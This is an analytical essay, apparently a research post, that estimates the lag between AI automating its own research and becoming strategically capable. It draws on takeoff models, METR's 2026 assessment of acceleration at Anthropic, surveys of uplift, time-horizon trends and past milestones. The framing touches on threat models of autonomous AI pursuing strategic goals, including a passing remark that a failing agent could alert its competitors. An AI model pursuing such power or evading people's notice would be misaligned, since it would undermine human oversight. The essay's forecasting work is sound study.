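Interviews with researchers suggest that compute matters, but less than the lower estimate implies. AI researchers whom Kokotajlo and Lifland interviewed for *AI 2027* thought they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. In a separate survey, five researchers imagined replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much labour, but on average they expected overall AI progress to be only 5 times as fast. If half of progress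 comes from software, that would require software to improve about 10 times as fast, which is more than the manufacturing estimate allows.

When the same five researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, their answers implied a 14-fold speedup rather than a fivefold one, according to Forethought. They were guessing about a situation nobody has experienced, and their answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. Davidson's own estimate, in Forethought's study of compute bottlenecks, was a cautious 10–40% chance that software alone would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

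### If some work always needs people

The derivation of b also assumed that AI does all the research. METR's simpler model of February 2026, which has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33, assumes instead that automation approaches 100% but never reaches it. By Amdahl's law, if AI does a fraction f of the work almost instantly, labour becomes

1/(1 − f)

times as productive. At 50% automation this is 2, at 90% it is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The last few percent therefore matter most, and they take a long time. With METR's inputs, getting from 50% to 99% requires somewhere between a thousand and 240 million times as much effective compute.

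Even then, making labour 100 times as productive speeds up research by a factor of only 1.6 to 5 under METR's inputs, because the model also includes limited compute and diminishing returns to labour.

This is too little for software progress to accelerate by itself. If the company's compute and staff stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take between about 1.05 and 2 times as long as the one before, according to the model's equations. b is at least 1 across METR's whole range of inputs.

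Progress in the model is still very fast because compute keeps growing. The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times what it was at the start of 2026. METR didn't design the model to forecast takeoff, but its results suggest that if even a small part of research still needs people, the lag will depend heavily on how quickly companies can get more chips.

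METR chose this assumption to be conservative, but it may be too conservative. AI might later be able to do tasks it can't do today, and a company might redesign its research to avoid the few tasks that still need people. The assumption is more plausible for tasks that people want to keep for themselves, such as approving a risky training run.

### Work that takes time in any case

Some research steps have to happen in order. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. However many engineers join the project, they can't do it in ten minutes, because they have to try out one set of changes before they can plan the next. AI research has the same problem, since many experiments contain long chains of calculations in which each step needs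 the result of the one before. A million automated researchers would also have to learn from each other's results and avoid duplicating each other's work.

Better tools can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If the tools improve as quickly as the supply of research labour grows, the usual calculation with r still holds. If they improve more slowly, an explosion takes longer. If they improve slowly enough, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely, even when r is above 1. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied how fast these tools improve, and suggests giving larger and larger teams of AI agents the same research problem to see when extra agents stop helping.

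Training is the most obvious delay of this kind. Five two-month runs, one after another, would make the lag at least ten months however high r was, unless companies could shorten the runs.

Companies could probably shorten their training runs. If better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to finish in a third of the time and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. If the first run took two months and each later run took three quarters as long as the one before, five runs would take about six months, and Forethought calculates that the total would never exceed eight months, however many runs there were. If each run took nine tenths as long as the one before, the total would never exceed 20 months.

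Efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make the AI better, so progress accelerates less than it would if training were instant. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain would make the interval from automated research to strongly superhuman AI up to three times as long. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving a model's tools or fine-tuning it instead of training a new one from scratch.

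## What does the acceleration measured in 2026 say about the lag?

The historical estimates of r and b come from years when people did nearly all AI research. By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of it, and METR was able to look for the effects inside Anthropic, a leading AI company. It estimated that by October the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it used to. People were still directing the research, so this is evidence about the period leading up to automated research, and only indirectly about what follows it.

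### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on eleven weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it. They interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). They also studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staffing, and employee surveys. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could turn down requests for data.

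METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. If the scores are plotted against time, the pace of progress is the slope of the line. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the day when most employees could start using them. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main result, and Lorica adds the lower figure for an analysis that includes other companies' models:

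| Estimate | Pace compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times |

The overall judgement also used evidence other than the index, and METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Not everyone on the team agreed on a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's models had also improved relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more unusual than it was.

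A one-time jump from a single very good model would bring research parity closer without speeding up later progress, whereas a lasting increase in the rate of progress could also shorten the lag. The public models' scores alone could be explained by a one-time jump when Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, arrived. But the unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly afterwards, which makes a lasting increase more likely.

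The trend could have both jumped and steepened. A LessWrong user refitted METR's chart in dprkay (2026), *dprkay's Shortform*, and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to start using the new model, raised the ratio to 1.69. These fits use few models with wide error bars, but they suggest that the lasting acceleration could be somewhat smaller than a doubling.

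Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and mark where the redacted evidence had mattered.

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August the company said in its public risk report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. It was less certain in the private version, from which METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

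### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

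The AI Futures Project combined METR's two estimates. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same answer. If the causes multiply, and AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, then AI contributes

2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or about 1.15. If the total acceleration was only 1.3 times, the same method gives 1.2 for AI, and if it was 3 times, 2.4. The figure of 1.7 is therefore in the middle of a wide range, even before allowing for doubt about the 80%.

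In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's guess gives AI too much credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Using a model by Greenblatt, Tadepalli calculated that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, even with no additional help from AI.

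This matters for the lag even if AI was the reason Anthropic moved the chips. A company can shift chips from other work to experiments only until few are left. After that, experiment compute can grow no faster than the company's total compute.

Google DeepMind's recovery in 2026 is weaker evidence against a large effect from AI. Its public models largely caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the best internal models gave their owners a decisive advantage, DeepMind should have fallen further behind, because its internal models were weaker. Tadepalli concedes that a gap between the internal models probably remains, and DeepMind could have caught up for other reasons.

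### Why doubling productivity doesn't double the pace

If AI makes every researcher twice as productive, progress speeds up by much less than a factor of two. Cotra gives two reasons. Progress comes from both better software and growth in training compute, and more productive researchers speed up only the first. Finding better software also takes experiments, which need compute as well as labour.

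Suppose that software supplied a share s of earlier progress, and that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If AI multiplies labour by L, and experiment compute is C times what it would have been on its old trend, then

pace = (1 − s) + s × √(L × C)

With experiment compute on trend, C is 1 and the results are:

| Labour uplift | Pace if s is one half | Pace if s is two thirds |
|---:|---:|---:|
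| 1.3 | 1.07 | 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 12 | 2.23 | 2.64 |

Doubling the pace requires a labour uplift of 9 if software accounted for half of earlier progress, or about 6 if it accounted for two thirds. Cotra allowed for more uncertainty and gave a range of 4 to 9. But if Anthropic had also doubled its experiment compute relative to trend, the required uplift would be half as large.

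Cotra then adjusts the uplift upwards, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. In the past, companies made up for ideas getting harder to find by hiring more people and buying more chips. Once progress is twice as fast, ideas get harder to find twice as fast, but the company can't hire twice as fast. AI must therefore help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks the uplift might need to be about 10 after several months of this, although she says much higher or lower figures are plausible.

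The table shows why a 1.7-fold acceleration surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, Kokotajlo put coding uplift at 2. Even if AI had helped as much with all other research, this simple formula would give a pace of about 1.2 or 1.3. A pace of 1.7 needs a labour uplift of roughly 4 to 6. The project's August model is more complicated, but even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive of the three forecasters', it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress that much by November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller effect, 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

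### What researchers say about their own uplift

Anthropic's staff do report uplifts as large as Cotra's calculation requires. In informal polls on the messaging service Slack, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October 2026. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, since employees answered with emoji reactions and little deliberation. Other estimates are far lower:

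| Who and when | Estimated uplift |
|---|---:|
| Participants in a METR study, early 2026 | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 | 1.25 |
| Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.4, rising to 1.6 |
| Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, October 2026 | 12 |

The figures for engineers come from *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos. METR's figures are probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might make them work without it. The staff surveys differ in ways that could exaggerate the trend. The September figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the April figure is a geometric mean, as the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes. The October figure comes from an informal poll.

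METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in a review of the company's February risk report. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and its earlier research had shown that people struggle to estimate their uplift accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative answer.

Code records aren't much clearer. In one of METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code implies an uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. That is compatible with Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 and with much higher ones.

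Tadepalli tests a large uplift by asking what a company would give up to keep it. Suppose AI makes researchers 7 times as fast, and quadrupling the staff would make research only twice as fast. Matching the AI would then take 49 times as many people, so the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree.

OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. By Tadepalli's account, the median researcher would give up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumption, losing 40% of the staff slows research by a factor of 1.3, so the newer AI gives an uplift of about 1.3 over GPT-5.2. Because GPT-5.2 was already a useful research tool, the uplift over having no AI must be higher.

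The trade-off question is still the better one, because asking people about giving up colleagues makes them consider all of their work. Otherwise they can easily think of a day when AI saved them a week of work and report that saving as if it applied to everything they do. The question is also close to the definition of research parity, so companies that asked it regularly, and compared AI with no AI, could see the start of the lag approaching.

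### Tests of research judgement

A shortage of chips soon limits the gains from faster coding alone, so evidence about research taste is especially useful. In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which tested how well AI chooses experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended AI research tasks. They designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, which separates taste from coding skill.

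Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best expert attempt on each task. The best AI's efficiency on this measure had doubled about every three months since December 2025. On this trend, the best AI in December would have been about a quarter as efficient as the best expert.

An earlier result suggested the same conclusion. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Opus 5 matched human experts in taste on tasks with checkable answers, according to the AI Futures Project.

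If these gains carry over to real research, they weaken the argument that a shortage of chips will soon slow automated researchers, since an AI that learns twice as much from each experiment needs half as many. But Jaffe and Sherburn had already chosen the eight problems, and at an AI company much of the skill lies in deciding which problems deserve months of work. In METR's November tests, AI still failed at one such open-ended job, designing useful evaluations. The 24 experts may also have been weaker than the best researchers at a leading company, whom a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) has to match.

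OpenAI's "automated research intern", announced on 6 September 2026, is harder to interpret because it still works under human direction. FutureSearch (2026) estimated only a 43% chance that the announcement met a strict version of OpenAI's goal, mainly because that version required autonomy. A system that needs a researcher to define each task could raise labour uplift considerably without bringing the company to research parity.

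Anthropic was in a similar position. METR found that AI could not yet contribute both autonomously and very significantly to the most important parts of training, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). Researchers described early signs that it might soon.

### Extrapolating to superintelligence

Cotra argues that a naive extrapolation from METR's report leads to superintelligence within a year. The argument needs several premises:

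1. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, and AI is now the main reason.
2. Since labour is only one input to progress, AI must already be speeding up researchers by about 10 times.
3. More capable AI will speed them up further, which will produce more capable AI sooner.
4. This feedback will outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and no shortage of compute or data will stop it.

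METR's evidence supports the first premise fairly well. The second depends on the simple model above and on how much experiment compute grew. The third is likely to hold for at least a while, since AI still has research tasks left to take over. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. The result depends most on the fourth premise, and Cotra makes her conclusion conditional on it.

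We can't tell from the acceleration so far whether the fourth premise is true. While AI is taking over more research tasks, progress can speed up even if each software improvement is much harder to find than the last. Once AI does all of them, that source of acceleration is gone, and whether progress keeps speeding up depends on b. Progress at a company could therefore look much the same in 2026 whether b turns out to be 0.7 or 1.2.

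The extrapolation also needs to know how fast the pace is growing, and METR's headline figure gives only its current level. Suppose progress now runs at twice the historical pace. The time it takes to make three or ten years of progress, measured at the historical rate, depends on what happens to the pace next:

| What happens to the pace | Three years' progress | Ten years' progress |
|---|---:|---:|
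| Stays at 2 times | 18 months | 60 months |
| Doubles every year | 12 months | 26 months |
| Doubles every six months | 10 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every three months | 7 months | 12 months |

If superintelligence is ten years away at the historical pace of progress, it arrives within a year only if the pace keeps doubling every three months. If it is three years away at that historical pace, doubling every year is almost enough.

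Two measurements are not enough to choose between these rows. In one variant of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assumed that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November. If this factor grows exponentially, it reaches 2.4 in May 2027 and 3.4 in November 2027. If only the amount above 1 grows exponentially, as the AI Futures Project assumes for coding uplift, the factor reaches about 3.5 in May 2027 and 9.6 in November 2027.

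### The November forecasts

The AI Futures Project tried several ways of extrapolating from the evidence, with these results for the arrival of a SAR:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the rise in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | late 2027 |
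| Extend the growing effect of each index point on software research | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The simulations gave a date later than February when they also had to match the assumed 1.2-fold acceleration in May, because matching it implied slower growth between May and November.

Lifland, Halstead and Kokotajlo all came to expect a SAR much sooner. In August, Kokotajlo gave a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, and Halstead's was January 2029. By November, all three thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

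The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Most of them depend on the same few months of data, much of it from one company. The date from the filtered simulations is based on futures that were very unlikely under the model. In the median filtered simulation, AI already had the research taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026. If the model failed because it leaves something out, such as an unexpected increase in experiment compute, selecting the simulations that happen to fit won't correct it. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

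Mowshowitz takes the acceleration seriously but still puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

The forecasters also gave TED-AI, which would match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Such a forecast implies an estimate of the lag. Suppose a forecaster gives a SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. Since TED-AI should not come first, the forecaster must think that if a SAR arrives before 2028, TED-AI has about a 71% chance (50/70) of arriving before 2028 too, probably within months of the SAR.

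METR's findings are good evidence for raising the 70%. They are much weaker evidence for the 71%, which depends on how fast research goes once AI is doing all of it and on how well progress in research carries over to everything else. Tadepalli makes this objection to the November forecasts. People who expect a long lag often accept that AI research will be automated soon, but think the delay will come afterwards, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI research. METR's measurements at Anthropic shouldn't change their minds.

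### Progress on well-specified tasks

The evidence is even less direct for strategic capability, because the index measures performance on tasks that a computer program or a language model can grade. METR warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond such tasks to "messy" ones. A negotiation or an election campaign has no answer key. Its result may not be known for months, and a good strategist can still lose through bad luck.

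If strategic skill improves along with the index, the acceleration will shorten the lag. Suppose strategically capable AI is three years of progress beyond research parity at the historical pace. At the pace METR estimated for October 2026, that progress would take 18 months, or 12 to 28 months across the range METR considered plausible. Full automation should make progress faster than it was in October, so the lag would probably be shorter than this.

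The same acceleration could lengthen the lag if strategic skill doesn't improve along with the index. Suppose research parity was due in 2030 and strategically capable AI in 2031. Faster progress on well-specified tasks brings parity forward to 2028, but strategically capable AI still arrives in 2031 because strategic skill depends on experience in the world. The lag therefore grows from one year to three. Automated researchers might use some of the extra time to find better ways of teaching strategy, but the benchmark gains of 2026 give little indication of how long that would take.

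## What do past intervals between AI milestones show?

Nobody has yet seen AI go from research parity to strategic capability, but it has passed comparable milestones in other skills. In some cases, AI reached a level in one field and later reached the same level in another. In others, it advanced within a single field, as in chess, Go and mathematics, where it went from human ability to the best human level or beyond.

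### Reading a lag from two trends

Suppose an AI can do programming tasks that take people 20 hours, but only one-hour tasks in some other field. If its time horizon doubles every four months in both fields, the other field needs log₂(20) ≈ 4.3 doublings to reach 20 hours, which takes about 17 months. In general, if one horizon is k times as long as the other and both double every d months, the shorter one trails by

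lag = d × log₂(k)

Doubling d doubles the lag, but doubling k adds only d months. This helps, because horizon lengths are less certain than their growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the estimated human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If only one of the two fields had that error, the lag would be wrong by about five months.

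The formula fails if the trends aren't parallel. Suppose the programming horizon doubles every four months and the other every eight. Programming passed the one-hour level 17 months ago, but the other field needs another 35 months to reach 20 hours. The lag also keeps growing at higher levels:

| Doubling time in the trailing field | Lag at 20 hours | Lag at 640 hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 13 months | 8 months |
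| 4 months | 17 months | 17 months |
| 6 months | 26 months | 36 months |
| 8 months | 35 months | 55 months |

Doubling times also change. Greenblatt estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that time horizons on METR's tasks had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that doubling took 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A 20-fold gap would take 30 months to close at the historical rate and 19 months at the 2025 rate. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), by November 2026 the best models could do tasks that take people about a working week, and the doubling time had fallen to 3.6 months. At that rate, the same gap would take less than 16 months to close.

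Doublings also differ in how much progress they represent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A field with a 3-minute horizon might catch up with one at 30 minutes much sooner than the formula predicts.

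### Time horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from nine existing benchmarks. In science questions, mathematics contests and software, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In computer use, where an AI operates websites and desktop programs, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. With a four-month doubling time, the formula puts computer use 21 to 27 months behind the other domains. METR's own estimate was about two years.

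That comparison is rough. METR often had only a model's overall score on a benchmark, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In computer use, the time a task takes people may also be a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which presents a harder computer-use benchmark, found that 44% of the tasks people find easy were still hard for AI agents, largely because of the perception and interaction they required. It concluded that time-horizon trends from software carry over only partially to computer use.

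Cyberattack skills have followed software much more closely. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks between late 2024 and February 2026, compared with 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. But in November 2025, AISI had estimated eight months for cyber tasks. For the same 20-fold gap, the formula would have given a lag of 35 months in November and 20 months in February.

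Self-driving improved the most slowly of the fields METR compared. Tesla's system took about 20 months to double how long it could drive without a failure. This measure differs somewhat from the time horizons used in other fields. At that rate, a 20-fold improvement takes about seven years. AI can also start from a very low level of ability at physical work. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

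### Tasks that are easy to check

In spring 2026, Redwood Research's Greenblatt estimated that, even within software, horizons were about 20 times as long on tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas as on METR's task suite. He had expected a fourfold gap, and thought a gap well above 100-fold was plausible. If horizons on METR's suite keep doubling every four months, they will take about 17 months to reach the spring 2026 level for the easily checked tasks. A fourfold gap would take 8 months to close, and a hundredfold gap 27.

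Easy checking helps in two ways. Companies can train AI on tasks that a computer can grade, and the AI can write its own tests and keep correcting its work until it passes them. Greenblatt gave an AI system two software projects that would each take 3 to 30 years of human labour, and it did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task that was also easy to check, it made only about a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas and choosing between them.

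These trends probably aren't parallel. Greenblatt thinks each doubling on easily checked tasks has become easier than the last, because an AI that can spot and fix its own mistakes can keep working on longer projects. He also thinks judgment improves substantially more slowly than general skill at acting as an agent. In fields where companies do little direct training, he attributes most gains in judgment to pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text and other data. He thinks pretraining progresses perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If judgment took 8 to 12 months to double on some comparable scale, a 20-fold gap would take about three to four years to close.

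But judgment may improve faster than that. In the spring, Greenblatt thought that at the current rate of progress, AI was at least several years from matching top experts at getting results from expensive experiments. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead of human experts on Jaffe and Sherburn's test of research taste. AI was still behind in other kinds of judgment. In tests that Kinniment and colleagues published in November, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reported.

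The required success rate also matters. Greenblatt expected that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on easily checked programming tasks that take people years or decades. For a 90% success rate, he expected the tasks to be only hours or days long. A high success rate matters more for goals like winning an election, because a party can't rerun an election it has lost, as an AI can retry a program that fails its tests.

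AI also does worse on companies' everyday work than on benchmarks. Greenblatt estimated that horizons were two or three times shorter on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies than on METR's suite, which would mean a lag of four to six months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If horizons double every four months, real work would trail benchmarks by 20 or 21 months.

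Naam inferred the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so his ratios are less certain than direct measurements. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. If this slower growth continues, the lag will be longer than 21 months.

### From ordinary player to champion

In chess, AI took decades to go from ordinary human ability to the best. The program Mac Hack played in tournaments in 1967 at about the level of an ordinary club player, and Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Later crossings in other games were faster, although they also started from higher levels:

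| Game | Starting point | Best-human level | Interval |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Chess | Ordinary club player, 1967 | Beat the world champion, 1997 | 30 years |
| Chess | Master, 1983 | Beat the world champion, 1997 | 14 years |
| Go | Beat a professional with a four-stone head start, 2012 | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, 2016 | 4 years |
| Two-player no-limit poker | Lost to leading professionals, 2015 | Beat leading professionals, 2017 | Under 2 years |
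| Dota 2 (a team video game) | Lost to professional teams, August 2018 | Beat the world champions, April 2019 | 8 months |

The two chess rows show that the interval depends heavily on its starting point. An AI that has the strategic skill of an ordinary manager when it reaches research parity has much further to go than one that already matches a good chief executive. Nobody has a rating scale for strategic skill that could distinguish the two.

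Years may also be the wrong unit for measuring these intervals. Suppose crossing the human range in some skill takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute. That takes three years if effective compute grows tenfold a year, but only one if it grows a thousandfold a year. The AI Futures Model therefore uses past crossings to help estimate how quickly research taste improves with effective compute rather than with time.

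The model's users still have to decide how closely research taste resembles the skills that AI has already mastered. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead's median estimate of the rate of improvement was 2.69 on the model's scale, about midway between Lifland's and Kokotajlo's.

### From olympiad medals to open problems

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports that one of the company's internal models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. This problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. In about 14 months, AI had gone from the level of the best school students to solving a problem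 that professional mathematicians had been unable to solve.

The trend formula would have predicted a much longer interval. Olympiad contestants get an average of 90 minutes per problem. Suppose, generously, that Navier–Stokes would have taken an expert ten years of full-time work, or about 20,000 hours. Going from 90 minutes to 20,000 hours takes nearly 14 doublings, or four and a half years at four months each.

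One reason for the difference is that a company can solve a single famous problem with AI that succeeds on fewer than 50% of problems of that difficulty. The company can try many problems and approaches, and it needs only one proof that works. A first success may therefore come years before AI can do the same kind of work reliably. Strategic capability requires greater reliability, because an agent whose attempts fail can lose its money and allies, or alert the people it is competing against.

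Mathematics also shows that AI can exceed the best people in one field before it can run a research company. When OpenAI announced the solution, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation, but people still set the priorities and judged the results.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*AI 2027* predicted a whole sequence of milestones, so its authors can compare reality with a schedule. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026, they found that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Individual results varied:

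| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |

The overall figure was 58–66% when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions. METR's time horizon at 80% reliability was either slightly ahead of schedule or a third behind, depending on whether it is compared with the graph published with the scenario or the model behind that graph. The two differ because the graph contained an error.

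A slower pace lengthens the intervals between milestones as well as delaying their dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff, originally one year long, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, it would take about two years, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace of progress to 70–90% of the pace in its scenario. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The scenario's predictions about coding automation in early 2026 had held up well, but its predictions for the middle of the year were "more of a miss". It predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects and give top priority to acquiring compute, but neither seemed to have happened. The group's largest quantitative error was overestimating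 how much the public would be thinking about AI.

AI's contribution to research was also well behind schedule in August, but by November it was ahead. Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR's estimates for Anthropic were right, AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario didn't reach until five months later. New evidence about one company had reversed this measure within three months, so a single grading of 65% or 75% is a weak basis for predicting the next interval.

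*AI 2027* was still closer than most forecasts, which tended to be too slow rather than too fast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected it to be slower. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

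The grading is better evidence about when the lag will start than about how long it will last, because every milestone graded so far comes before the Automated Coder. Stretching the scenario's later intervals by the same factor assumes that whatever slowed AI progress in 2025 will also slow it once AI does the research.

### Clear scores and cheap feedback

Most of these cases involve skills that can be clearly scored, and people chose many of the tests because they expected AI to improve at them. METR acknowledges in its note on limitations that benchmark designers mostly make tasks that AI can't do yet but may do in a year or two. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance dropped substantially when METR had people judge AI's work as a whole instead of grading it automatically. METR's comparison of fields also left out most of the skills needed in management,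 one of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States.

Strategy has few clear measures of success, and its results come slowly. Even in poker, where the score is clear, Libratus played 120,000 hands against four professionals in 2017 so that luck wouldn't decide the result. Suppose an AI would win 60% of evenly matched election campaigns. A tester would need about 150 campaigns to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that it did better than chance. An AI can run 150 software tests in an afternoon, but 150 campaigns would take years unless many ran at once. If strategy lacks other useful training data, the shortage of results would also slow training.

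Of the fields METR compared, self-driving is probably the most like strategy in that real-world mistakes have serious consequences. Suppose strategic skill is behind research skill by a factor of 20 when AI reaches research parity. Strategic skill would take 17 months to reach the level research skill had at that point if it improved at software's four-month doubling time, and about seven years at self-driving's. Nobody has measured either the gap or the doubling time for strategy.

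## Does skill at AI research carry over to strategic skill?

If skill at AI research carries over to strategy, AI could become strategically capable soon after research parity without anyone deliberately teaching it politics or management. An AI that had learned to plan long projects, weigh evidence and correct its own mistakes would already have many of the skills it needed to run an election campaign. If little carries over, AI could be better than anyone at research and still be bad at politics, and the lag would last until it had learned strategy some other way.

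### Why it might not carry over

Reed expects little to carry over. He argues in these steps:

1. AI gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no records of people doing the work.
3. An AI that learns more from each example still learns nothing where there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap, because success depends on what real people want and know, and only dealing with them reveals that.
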